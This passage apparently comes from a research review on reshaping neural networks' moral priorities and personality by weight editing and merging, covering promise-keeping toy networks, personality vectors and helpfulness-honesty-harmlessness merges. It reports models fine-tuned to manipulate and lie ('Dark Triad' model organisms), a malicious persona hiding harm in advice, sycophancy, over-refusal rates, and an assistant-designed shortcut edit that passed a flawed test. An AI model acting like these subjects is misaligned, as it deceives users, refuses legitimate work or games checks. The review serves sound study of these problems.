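A network that always picks the first option would choose the larger group half the time without weighing anything. Ji therefore presented every conflict twice, with the two workshops in opposite orders, and recorded which workshop the network picked, whatever its label. The lenient score counts presentations, while the strict score gives credit for a case only if the network chose the larger group in both orders. With three cases, the two scores can come apart like this:

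| Case | Original order | Reversed order | Lenient points | Strict points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | larger group | larger group | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | larger group | promised group | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | promised group | promised group | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | | | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

A network that always picks the first option would get 50% on the lenient score and 0% on the strict one.

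Ji also tracked accuracy on the two factual questions, accuracy on agreement cases, and order consistency, which is how often the network picks the same workshop in both orders. Case 3 counts as consistent, although it earns no points. A change in priorities was supposed to leave each measure within five percentage points of its original value. Without these checks, a network that could no longer tell which group was larger might look like one that had changed its priorities.

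Large language models need this precaution too. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, and derived a ranking of moral principles from the answers where one existed. In 26 of 30 sets of questions, reversing the order of the options changed the result. When the team pooled the answers over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, but for three of those four it matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less stable than they would be in ordinary use. Still, a lenient score also averages over orders, so it can mislead in the same way.

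### Between the two parents

The plain average of the two parents chose the larger group in 60% of conflict presentations. In each of the 12 runs, and in both orders, the merged network chose the larger group in the three cases where the larger workshop would help three more people, and kept the promise in the two cases where it would help only one more.

The merged network kept a promise when breaking it would help one extra person and broke it when that would help three. Neither parent does this, and no training example required it. We would expect this kind of compromise if the promise model's lead for keeping a promise shrinks, or the benefit model's lead for breaking it grows, as the gap in people helped widens. The 60% score depends on the mix of test cases. If only one of the five had had a gap of three, the same behaviour would have scored 20%.

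The merged network chose the larger group in 97.5% of presentations when the benefit model had a 75% share. To test whether disturbing the weights alone could cause this, Ji moved the promise model the same distance in five random directions for each run. These networks chose the larger group in 2.0% of presentations at the 75% distance and in none at the midpoint. The plain average still answered all the factual questions and agreement cases correctly, and its choices did not depend on the order of the options.

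However, of the five test cases, the two with a gap of one also had the largest promised groups, of four and five people. The merged network might have been protecting promised groups because they were larger, regardless of the gap.

### A wider grid and a gradient edit

Ji trained 12 new pairs of parents on groups of up to ten people and tested them on every combination of a promised group of one, three or five people and an alternative that would help one, two, three or four more. This time Ji compared three ways of changing the promise model's weights by the same amount: moving towards the benefit model, moving in a random direction, and taking a single gradient step on training examples labelled with the benefit model's answers. These examples included the factual questions and the agreement cases, so the gradient step would tend to preserve the promise model's answers to them.

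The sizes below are percentages of the overall size of the promise model's weights.

| Size of change | Direction | Larger group chosen (strict) | Larger group identified | Promised workshop identified | Agreement cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | towards benefit model | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 10% | gradient | 18.8% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 20% | towards benefit model | 25.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
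| 20% | gradient | 97.9% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| 20% | random | 0.0% | 96.6% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| 40% | towards benefit model | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 40% | gradient | 100.0% | 75.3% | 39.1% | 70.8% |
| 40% | random | 0.0% | 87.1% | 100.0% | 90.3% |

At 20%, moving towards the benefit model switched every case with a gap of four and no case with a smaller gap, in all 12 runs. This settles the question about the flawed test cases, because it shows that the network was responding to the difference in size between the groups and not to their ratio or to the size of the promised group. It gave up a promise to five people to help nine, but kept a promise to one person when it could have helped four.

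The gradient step changed far more choices at the same size, but it also made the network worse at answering factual questions. In one run, when asked whether a workshop for one person or a workshop for two helped more people, the edited network picked the workshop for one. It's hard to credit a network with putting the larger group first when it can't reliably tell which group is larger. At every size where the gradient step changed any choices, it also broke the five-point limit.

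The comparison favours merging, though, because the merge could draw on a model already trained to the target policy and the gradient step could not. Ji also took only one step, whereas the benefit model came from 150 ordinary training steps, which did no such damage. The result at 40% is also less impressive than it looks, since a change of that size may have moved the weights as far as the benefit model or past it.

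Random changes of equal size are a useful but imperfect control because, as Ji acknowledges, two changes of the same size can disturb a network's answers to very different degrees. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of activation steering, added a stricter control by choosing random directions that disturbed the answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real intervention did. The real intervention still had a clear effect, while the controls had almost none. Nobody has applied that control to Ji's networks.

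Random changes may also have larger effects in large models. Gan and Isola, in *Neural Thickets* (2026), found that many random changes to the weights of a large pretrained model improve its performance on some task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 random changes at several sizes and found improvements on school mathematics problems in 12 of 18 models. For the three behaviours that were most sensitive to the exact weights, it found no improvements in any model. Anyone repeating Ji's test on a large language model therefore can't assume that the random control will stay near zero.

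### A shortcut that passes the test

Ji also tried a direct edit, on a different network that reads written descriptions of the workshops. For each of the three questions, this network has a separate column of weights in its first layer. If x stands for the descriptions and u for the column belonging to the question, the scores for the two options are

$$V\tanh(W_x x + u + a) + c$$

where the other letters are weights that all the questions share. Ji overwrote the column for "Which option should the group choose?" with a copy of the column for "Which option helps more people?" From then on, the two questions gave identical scores for any pair of workshops.

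In all 12 training runs, the strict score for choosing the larger group rose from 0% to 100%. Agreement cases and order consistency stayed at 100%, whereas random changes of the same size reduced them to 91.1% and 84.7%. The factual answers also stayed at 100%, but this was guaranteed because the edit did not change the columns for the factual questions.

Ji then scored the same answers against a different target, which was for the network to keep a promise if breaking it would help one or two more people and to break it if that would help at least three more.

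| | Gap of 3 or more: chose larger group | Gap of 1 or 2: kept promise |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Copied column | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Random change of equal size | 0.6% | 96.7% |

The edited network kept no promises. Given a choice between a promised workshop for four people and an unpromised one for five, it picked the one for five. Promises no longer affected its choices, and it was answering a factual question instead of the moral one.

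This result met the first target, which a network can satisfy by always picking the larger group. But that target could not distinguish a network that gives promises little weight from one that ignores them. Ji applied the second target only after the predictions had been made, and nobody had designed the edit to meet it. The plain average of the promise and benefit models does better in this respect, because it kept its promises at a gap of one.

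The result of a pilot with YOLO11n, a network that finds objects in photographs, had a similarly mundane explanation. Ji raised three of its weights to make it report more small bottles, cups and bowls. It then found 9 of 43 small objects instead of 3, but its false alarms for these objects rose from 15 to 24. Rescaling the original network's confidence scores gave the same detections as the edit on all 128 images. The edit had made the network more likely to report objects it already detected with low confidence, but no better at recognising small objects.

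### Editing the weight of a promise

A further experiment set a target that the shortcut could not meet. It used the network whose promise weight Ji lowered from 12.04 to 2.5. That network also has a weight for formal pledges, which Ji lowered from 24.07 to 4.5. It would then take three extra people to outweigh a promise and five to outweigh a pledge.

These are direct edits and not merges, and Ji fixed the new values before scoring any cases.

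In one run, the edited network kept a promise to three people when the alternative would help five (3 + 2.5 = 5.5 against 5) but broke it when the alternative would help six. It kept a pledge to three people when the alternative would help six (7.5 against 6) but broke it when the alternative would help eight. The strict scores below are averaged over six training runs.

| | Promise kept, gap 1–2 | Larger group chosen over promise, gap 3–6 | Pledge kept, gap 1–4 | Larger group chosen over pledge, gap 5–6 |
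|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Promise weight edited | 91.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Both weights edited | 91.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| "Who helps more people" shortcut | 0.0% | 100.0% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Random change of equal size | 56.7% | 47.5% | 97.9% | 6.7% |

The edit of both weights and the shortcut have identical scores on large gaps, so a test needs small gaps to distinguish them. On small gaps, the edit kept every commitment that the original network had kept, while the shortcut lost most of them.

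The edit missed some pledges it should have overridden because two of the six networks sometimes treated a room number in the description as the number of people. It also created ties, since a pledge to three people and an ordinary promise to five both score 7.5. The program breaks ties by choosing the option that comes first, so order consistency fell from 98.1% to 96.8%, a drop well within the five-point limit.

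Ji did not try merging, but a merge could have produced the same policy as the hand-made edit. This would work with a second parent that counts people in the same way and gives promises and pledges no weight. If that parent has an 80% share of the average, the promise weight falls to 12.04 × 0.2 ≈ 2.4 and the pledge weight to 24.07 × 0.2 ≈ 4.8. The merged model would then switch at gaps of three and five, as the edited model does. The same merge could not weaken promises and leave pledges alone, however, because averaging with this parent shrinks both weights by the same factor. That would take a parent that already treats the two differently, whereas an editor who knows what each number does can change either weight separately.

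### Finding the right weights in an ordinary model

To edit an ordinary language model in this way, someone or something would first have to find the right weights. The study's title refers to one proposal for doing this, weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model reads another network's weights and rewrites them to fit a plain-language description, without training. Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the term on November 2, 2026. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) summarises their main results, including that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. If weight-space programming worked for moral priorities, nobody would need a parent model that already had the desired priority.

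So far, the method works best on tasks that a few explicit rules can handle. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirmed that Astra can write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Two language models then translated one of these networks into a short program that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested. But when Astra wrote networks to recognise handwritten digits, a task with no obvious rules, they averaged 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained network of the same design. Ji's scoring rule is much more like Breakout than digit recognition, but the importance an ordinary model gives to promises may not reduce to a few explicit rules.

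Ahmed found a different weakness by rearranging the order of the ten classes in a network that sorts photographs, then giving its weights to Claude Opus 5.5. The model correctly worked out which outputs belonged together but named them all wrongly because it relied on the usual order. An editor looking in a model's weights for how much importance it gives to promises could similarly find a real pattern and give it a familiar but wrong label. In the original report's test closest to ethics, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its user, but it could once it was allowed to inspect the models' attention patterns, which show how they relate one word to another.

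Results for editing language models vary widely. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 tasks and lowered the score of any edit that damaged other abilities. Several systems wrote small networks well, but when the task was to fix a language model, none came close to a repair fitted by gradient methods. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran 16 searches for useful edits, and in six of them Astra kept the original weights. Three searches on the same model and mathematics test produced gains of 29, 5 and 27 percentage points. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports edits as good as fine-tuning when the editor had sixteen examples and could run the model up to fifty times. All these edits targeted skills, or faults such as endless repetition, rather than how a model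 weighs one moral consideration against another.

### Where the method broke down

Ji's attempts to move beyond such transparent networks mostly failed before any merge could be judged. One pilot used a small transformer that played a colour game in which "copy red" should return red and "next green" should return blue. A second version also learned to answer "neutral" whenever the prompt contained the made-up word "zentrium". Ji then averaged this model equally with one trained on the ordinary game, to see whether the merged model would lose the extra rule but still play the game.

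None of the 12 training runs produced models that learned their rules well enough to meet the standard Ji had set in advance. On new sentence patterns, the model with the extra rule answered only 25.3% of unrelated prompts correctly. In one run, that model returned "neutral" for "copy red" even without the special word, and the merge corrected that answer. But for "next green" with the special word, the merged model returned green, which is wrong whether or not the rule applies. Because the parent models had not learned their rules well enough, these results are no evidence about whether merging can transfer a rule.

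Small language models that read whole scenarios had similar trouble. In three development runs, Ji tried to train one model to put promises first and another to switch at a set gap, but no run reached the required 90% on every measure. In the third run, the promise-first model handled new group sizes when the prompt format was familiar. When the format was new and the group sizes were familiar, it followed its policy in both orders in only a third of conflicts. Such a model has learned a response to a particular format, not a general disposition that a merge could pass on.

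The successful merges therefore come from tiny networks that received the morally relevant facts as numbers and did not have to infer from a description that a promise was at stake. The 12 training runs show that the result does not depend on a lucky starting point, but they all used the same few kinds of case. Moving all the way to the benefit model is not evidence of transfer, because it only reproduces a parent that Ji had already trained. The intermediate merges are informative because the merged network applied a consistent threshold that neither parent had.

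The work was also unblinded, since a language-model assistant both proposed the copied-column edit and designed the test it passed. Ji has drafted a stricter experiment in which a separate editor would see the model's weights and a description of the task, but not the test cases or a model trained to the target. The editor would have to commit to an edit and predict its effects before anyone scored it. Merging would be the comparison showing that the change is possible. Ji has not yet run the editing stage because none of the models trained for it passed the entry requirement.

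## Moving personality traits between language models

Ji did not test a merge in a language model, but other researchers have merged full-size ones to change their personality, which overlaps with ethics. Most of these researchers use the Big Five, a standard set of human personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Conscientious people tend to be diligent and reliable, and agreeable people tend to cooperate and avoid conflict.

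### Adding one trait

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, made task vectors for all five traits. Their base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small version of Meta's assistant. They fine-tuned it ten times, once for the high end and once for the low end of each trait, using 10,000 sample dialogues each time. They called the resulting vectors "personality vectors".

To measure personality, the team turned a standard 44-item questionnaire into interview questions, such as "Are you sometimes shy or inhibited?" They told the model to imagine being a real person and let it answer in its own words. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, its scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.92. The team also asked each model to describe itself in 300 words and counted the kinds of words that psychologists associate with each trait.

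They added one vector at a time to the base model, with merging coefficients from 0.1 to 2. The correlations between the questionnaire scores and the coefficient were above 0.9. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that adjusts the activity of selected neurons. Coefficients above 1 made a trait stronger than it was in the fine-tuned model. With the low-agreeableness vector at 1, the model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goals. At 2, it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game". The model followed instructions about equally well at every coefficient.

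### Subtracting a trait

Subtraction worked less well. The table gives the questionnaire scores after adding or subtracting each vector once.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Low-trait vector added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
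| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the score, as expected. Subtracting a low-trait vector also left all five scores below the base model's, although it should have raised them and Sun and colleagues write that it did. These scores were higher only than those from high-trait subtraction.

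Their explanation is that all ten vectors also share a component, because every fine-tuned model learned to chat like a person. If *c* is this shared component and *t* is the trait, the high-trait vector is roughly *c* + *t* and the low-trait vector is roughly *c* − *t*. Subtracting the low-trait vector adds *t* − *c*, so the model gains the trait but loses some of its ability to converse in character. Its answers began to include disclaimers that an AI has no feelings, which probably earned low scores on every trait.

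The same problem could arise with ethical traits. Subtracting a vector derived from a model trained to lie would remove whatever else that training taught, so the resulting model might talk less naturally and be no more honest. Taking half the difference between the high and low vectors would cancel *c* and leave *t*, but Sun and colleagues do not report trying this.

### Five traits at once

A character has more than one trait, so the team also merged five vectors at a time, choosing the high or low version of each, for 32 possible combinations. Instruction-following fell when the five coefficients summed to more than 2, so the team kept each coefficient between 0.1 and 0.4.

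They compared the merges with prompting, in which the prompt lists adjectives describing the personality the model should adopt. The table shows the average correlation between a trait's intended and measured strength, for Llama and for a repeat of the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| | Llama: questionnaire | Llama: word use | Qwen: questionnaire | Qwen: word use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
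| Prompting | 0.834 | 0.289 | 0.883 | 0.364 |
| Adjusting neurons | 0.429 | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.231 |
| Sum of vectors | 0.575 | 0.180 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| Sum with DARE | 0.646 | 0.304 | 0.613 | 0.242 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.103 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.282 | 0.608 | 0.248 |

Prompting controlled the questionnaire answers better than any merge did. The best merge did slightly better than prompting on word use in Llama, but prompting did much better on both measures in Qwen. A more detailed prompt raised Llama's questionnaire figure to 0.888 but lowered its word-use figure to 0.194, so a model can describe a personality more accurately while showing less of it in its writing.

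Sun and colleagues attribute the drop between the single-trait results, which were above 0.9, and the five-trait results to interference between the vectors. The vectors have cosine similarities above 0.3 (0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction), whereas Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different skills were usually close to orthogonal. DARE, which removes some of each vector's entries, improved the result for both models. But the single-trait tests used coefficients up to 2, while the five-trait tests stopped at 0.4. Smaller coefficients produce smaller differences in personality, which are harder to detect, so interference may not account for the whole drop.

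### Other models with the same base

The experiments closest to transfer added the vectors to models that had already been changed by other training. The team fine-tuned Llama to play characters such as Beethoven, then merged in single traits. The Beethoven character's extraversion score rose from 2.4 to 3.9. When asked about being shy, the original character said he was and recalled an isolated childhood, while the merged version denied it and called himself a genius.

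The vectors also worked in Korean and Chinese models, although the team had made them from English dialogues. The high-extraversion vector raised the score from 3.15 to 4.44 in the Korean model and from 2.25 to 3.75 in the Chinese one. The low-extraversion vector had little effect, lowering the scores to 3.00 and 2.13. The Korean model answered the questionnaire in Korean, so the vectors must encode more than English phrases.

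In a model that can interpret images, the team merged the vectors into the part that handles language and left the image-processing part unchanged. They showed the merged models photographs that people with a strong trait had liked on Flickr, and ten human judges compared the models' reactions. The models tended to respond more favourably to photographs that matched their own trait. The merged models were slightly worse at understanding images.

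These transfers multiplied the personality vector by 1.4 and the changes from the receiving model's own fine-tuning by 0.6. The merge therefore weakened the Korean or Beethoven fine-tuning as well as adding a personality trait.

All the receiving models share Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their base, and the Qwen experiment used new vectors trained from Qwen's own weights, so the results do not show transfer between base models. A prompt describing a personality produced internal activity in the unmodified Llama that closely resembled that of the model fine-tuned for that personality. Sun and colleagues conclude that the base model can already represent the traits and that the vectors mainly bring them out. If so, a vector may be of little use in a model that represents personality differently.

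### Personality and moral character

The Big Five don't measure moral character directly, which limits how much these results matter for ethics. Some psychologists use a six-trait model, HEXACO, that adds Honesty–Humility. According to *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (2025), this trait addresses moral behaviour more explicitly, and people who score high on it tend not to manipulate others for personal gain. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reproduces some of its test questions, about whether someone would refuse even a very large bribe, or would steal a million dollars if they could never get caught. Sun and colleagues did not make a vector for Honesty–Humility.

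Conscientiousness includes reliability, which helps in keeping promises but also in assisting with wrongdoing. The word counts are even weaker evidence of an ethical disposition, because the count for conscientiousness includes words about morality, so a model can raise its score by mentioning right and wrong more often.

Agreeableness can work against honesty. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model for the personality vectors. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions about general facts, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Two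 models fine-tuned to sound colder were about as accurate as the originals or better.

Warmth and agreeableness are different traits, and nobody has shown that an agreeableness vector has this effect. But Sun and colleagues probably would not have detected it, because they tested whether merged models still followed instructions. The warm models showed the effect even though their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics were mostly unchanged.

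One moral fault can also increase without another. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) used activation steering to strengthen a model's antisocial traits. The model's score for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4, but its score for hiding a car's defect from a buyer stayed at 1. Transferring fairness towards colleagues may therefore not transfer honesty towards customers.

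### Self-description and action

Even with a vector for Honesty–Humility, a questionnaire would only measure how the model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves. Several studies have tested whether these self-descriptions predict behavior.

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 models personality questionnaires and behavioural tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, a model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user arguing for the other side. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people predicts, which is close to chance. Telling the models to adopt an agreeable persona greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on whether they gave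 in to the user.

The result might reflect a poor questionnaire. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), points out that even in people, correlations between broad traits and particular actions rarely exceed 0.20. They instead asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they meant to turn over cards cautiously in a gambling game. These answers predicted behaviour when the test followed in the same conversation, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding a test of implicit bias. Big Five answers still did not predict behaviour.

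In a separate conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, which suggests the models had been following their own earlier answers. For honesty it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so some self-descriptions may reflect a stable tendency. However, "honesty" here meant reporting confidence accurately, and the models had no incentive to lie. Across all the tests, only two of the 11 models still showed a reliable positive correlation in separate conversations.

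Human personality traits may also be the wrong categories for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits specific to these models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The models answered consistently, but on average their answers correlated at only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

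On one trait, how well a model engages with and adapts to the user, models' self-descriptions agreed much better with ratings by other AI models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18). Sun and colleagues compared their AI scorer, GPT-4o, with people, but both scored the same interview answers. Their agreement shows that GPT-4o read the answers correctly, but not whether the answers described the model accurately.

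A model's advice is closer to action than its questionnaire answers are. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations in which a user asks what to do. Across 25 models, self-reported values predicted the advice poorly. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option.

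The results are mixed. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas and asked them to agree with users' opinions. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. But on a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's average sycophancy score was 0.05 with a persona and 0.36 without one. Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with the models' default behaviour, which can miss the effect of agreeableness if taking on any persona makes a model less sycophantic.

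Most of these studies changed the prompt or compared existing models. Fine-tuning, like merging, changes the weights, and it may have a deeper effect. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models only on answers to questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The smallest training set had 36 items. The training changed the models' choices in moral dilemmas that were not in the questionnaires. In dilemmas where the harmful action is wrong by both duties and consequences, models trained on all three traits endorsed it 44% of the time, compared with 22% for the original models. They also told more lies for their own gain in a payoff game, averaging 1.44 out of a possible three, compared with 1.03 for the original models.

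The findings of Lulla and colleagues are the best reason to think that a personality vector could change a model's choices as well as its self-descriptions. But the researchers did not merge their models, and the models made only hypothetical choices, by giving a number. The training was also imprecise. Even the models trained for narcissism or psychopathy scored highest on Machiavellianism, so a task vector from one of them would carry a mixture of traits.

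### Merging trained characters

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three models 11 personas that were more closely related to ethics than the Big Five traits are. The personas included a candid one that puts the flourishing of humanity first, a loving one, and a malicious one that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice. Each persona began as a list of about ten first-person statements. The model first learned to imitate a larger model playing the persona, then trained on its own reflections and on conversations with itself.

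Each stage used LoRA to train a set of small matrices, called an adapter. The team merged the two adapters by adding them in fixed proportions. Both adapters had learned the same persona, so the merge combined two stages of one character's training and did not transfer the character to a model that lacked it.

Their test relied on a model's behaviour rather than its description of itself. They told the model to choose one of two traits to adopt, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and another AI model judged which it had chosen from its reply to an ordinary request. Over 25,000 replies, this gave a ranking of about 150 traits. Training for the flourishing persona moved the model towards ethical traits and away from flattery. After the three models had trained for the same personas, their rankings also became more alike, with the average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

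The ranking still mostly captures the models' manner. When the team asked several of the trained models where to buy steroids, all declined, but the personas worded their refusals differently. Maiya and colleagues have published the merged adapters, so other researchers could add the flourishing persona to a different fine-tuned version of the same base model and test whether the model's decisions change along with its tone.

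## Merging models trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Developers usually want an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims can conflict, as when a user asks for help with something dangerous. One approach is to train a separate model for each value, then average the models' weights in whatever proportions someone prefers. Merging coefficients of 70% for honesty and 30% for helpfulness then look like moral priorities, but the approach began with preferences that had little to do with morality.

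### One model per preference

Language models often learn preferences from a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. With two reward models, for example one for how complete a summary is and one for how accurate it is, a developer can train on a weighted sum of their scores. But every change in the weighting requires a new training run.

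Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoided the repeated runs by training one model per reward from the same starting weights and merging the models by a weighted average. To choose each model's share, they propose trying several options on validation examples and keeping the one that best meets the user's standard, which takes no further training. They compared these merges with models trained on weighted sums of the rewards. They measured how far each set of compromises between rewards fell short of an ideal, so lower scores are better. Merging scored 0.367 on news summaries, against 0.340 for separate training runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186, so merging did about as well with much less training.

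The method assumes that a merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of its parents' scores. If the parents score 9 and 3 for helpfulness, an equal merge should score at least 6. Rame and colleagues found this in their experiments, which also included captioning images and controlling a simulated walking body. Their merges, like others, depend on the parents having the same starting point.

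Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied the idea to individual users. They trained six models in three opposed pairs: simple or expert language, short or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly manner. A user picks one model from each pair, and the method averages the three models' weights on demand. Six models give only eight combinations, but 20 models in ten pairs would give 1,024. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged models won 55.2% of their comparisons with five other methods, the highest average. Human judges preferred a single model trained on all eight combinations, which won 58.7% of its comparisons, against 55.3% for the merged models.

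These are matters of taste, so it makes sense to let each user decide. The case for a user-controlled honesty setting is weaker, because other people may rely on what the assistant writes.

### Pareto frontiers

Researchers judge such methods by their Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other available model is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Suppose four models have these scores out of 10:

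| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful parent | 9 | 2 |
| Equal merge | 7 | 6 |
| Harmless parent | 3 | 8 |
| Another model | 5 | 5 |

The last model is not on the frontier, because the equal merge scores higher on both values. The other three are, because switching from any one of them to another improves one value and worsens the other. The best of the three depends on how the user weights the two values. A user who weights them equally would choose the merge, which averages 6.5 against 5.5 for either parent, but one who gives helpfulness 80% of the weight would choose the helpful parent (7.6 against 6.8 for the merge).

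Whether a model is on the frontier depends on which other models it is compared with. If someone trained a model that scored 8 on both values, the merge and the harmless parent would no longer be on the frontier.

### Merging models or mixing their data

An alternative to merging is to pool the training examples for all the values and train one model on them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, starting from two existing assistants, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They sorted ten datasets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better, into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. They trained one model on each group with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the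 other, without a separate reward model.

They then merged the five models using twelve existing methods and one of their own, RESM. RESM adds two steps to singular-vector merging. It sets each model's share in each layer according to that model's largest weight changes there, and it varies the amount of detail kept in each layer. For comparison, they also trained on three mixtures of the data. The best mixture used Hummer, a method for limiting conflict between datasets.

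The overall result is the average of the percentage gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the starting model.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Rewarded Soup | +9.60% | −0.16% |
| TSV-Merge | +13.00% | +2.45% |
| RESM | +14.97% | +3.36% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is the better approach, but whether it is depends on the merging method. On each model, only four of the thirteen merges beat the best data mixture, and only TSV-Merge and RESM did so on both. Plain Rewarded Soup did worse than the best mixture on both models, although the Llama comparison is doubtful because the published averages for the Llama mixture are higher than its individual test scores imply. Recalculated from those scores, the mixture's gain would be about 8.8%, less than Rewarded Soup's.

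Some models also did well without merging. Llama gained 9.68% when trained only on the data for helpfulness with harmlessness. In a separate experiment, it gained 13.00%, the same as TSV-Merge, when trained first on the data for helpfulness with honesty and then on the data for helpfulness with harmlessness.

### What the harmlessness score measured

Most of RESM's gain on Llama came from harmlessness, which rose by 34.72%, compared with 8.79% for honesty and 1.41% for helpfulness. The harmlessness score averages two tests. The first gives the model 1,817 dangerous requests and scores a point for each safe reply. The second uses 1,319 requests to measure over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request as if it were harmful. A higher score means fewer such refusals.

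| Llama-3-8B | Starting model | Best data mixture | RESM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 58.79 | 60.35 | 59.62 |
| Honesty | 53.50 | 55.60 | 58.20 |
| Safe replies to dangerous requests | 91.16 | 92.10 | 89.92 |
| Harmless requests answered | 26.97 | 50.11 | 69.27 |

The merged model was slightly less safe than the model it started from, giving about 183 unsafe replies compared with about 161. Its harmlessness average rose only because it answered about 560 more of the harmless requests.

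The headline figure alone would mislead readers into thinking that merging had made the model much less likely to do harm. It also doesn't show that the best data mixture was both safer and more helpful than the merge. If the harmlessness score had counted only replies to dangerous requests, the overall gain would have been about 2.9% for RESM and 2.5% for the mixture.

Reducing over-refusal is still an improvement. The original Llama model refused almost three-quarters of the harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that counted only safe replies. But averaging the two scores gives unsafe replies and needless refusals equal weight, so a developer who cares more about preventing dangerous help could reasonably prefer the mixture.

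The average score can rise even when two of the three individual scores fall. The model that gained 13.00% on average through sequential training lost 1.19% on helpfulness and 2.43% on honesty. Its harmlessness score rose by 42.59%, again because it refused less.

The same problem affects Yang and colleagues' conclusion that training for honesty weakens harmlessness. Honesty training increased the share of safe replies from both starting models, but the harmlessness score fell because the models also refused more harmless requests.

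On Mistral, RESM raised both parts of the harmlessness score, safe replies from 78.07 to 84.25 and answers to harmless requests from 74.68 to 80.25. But honesty did not transfer. The parent trained for honesty scored 65.20, compared with 62.17 for the starting model, yet all thirteen merges scored below the starting model, including RESM at 61.50. The three data mixtures also scored slightly below it, so merging may not be the cause.

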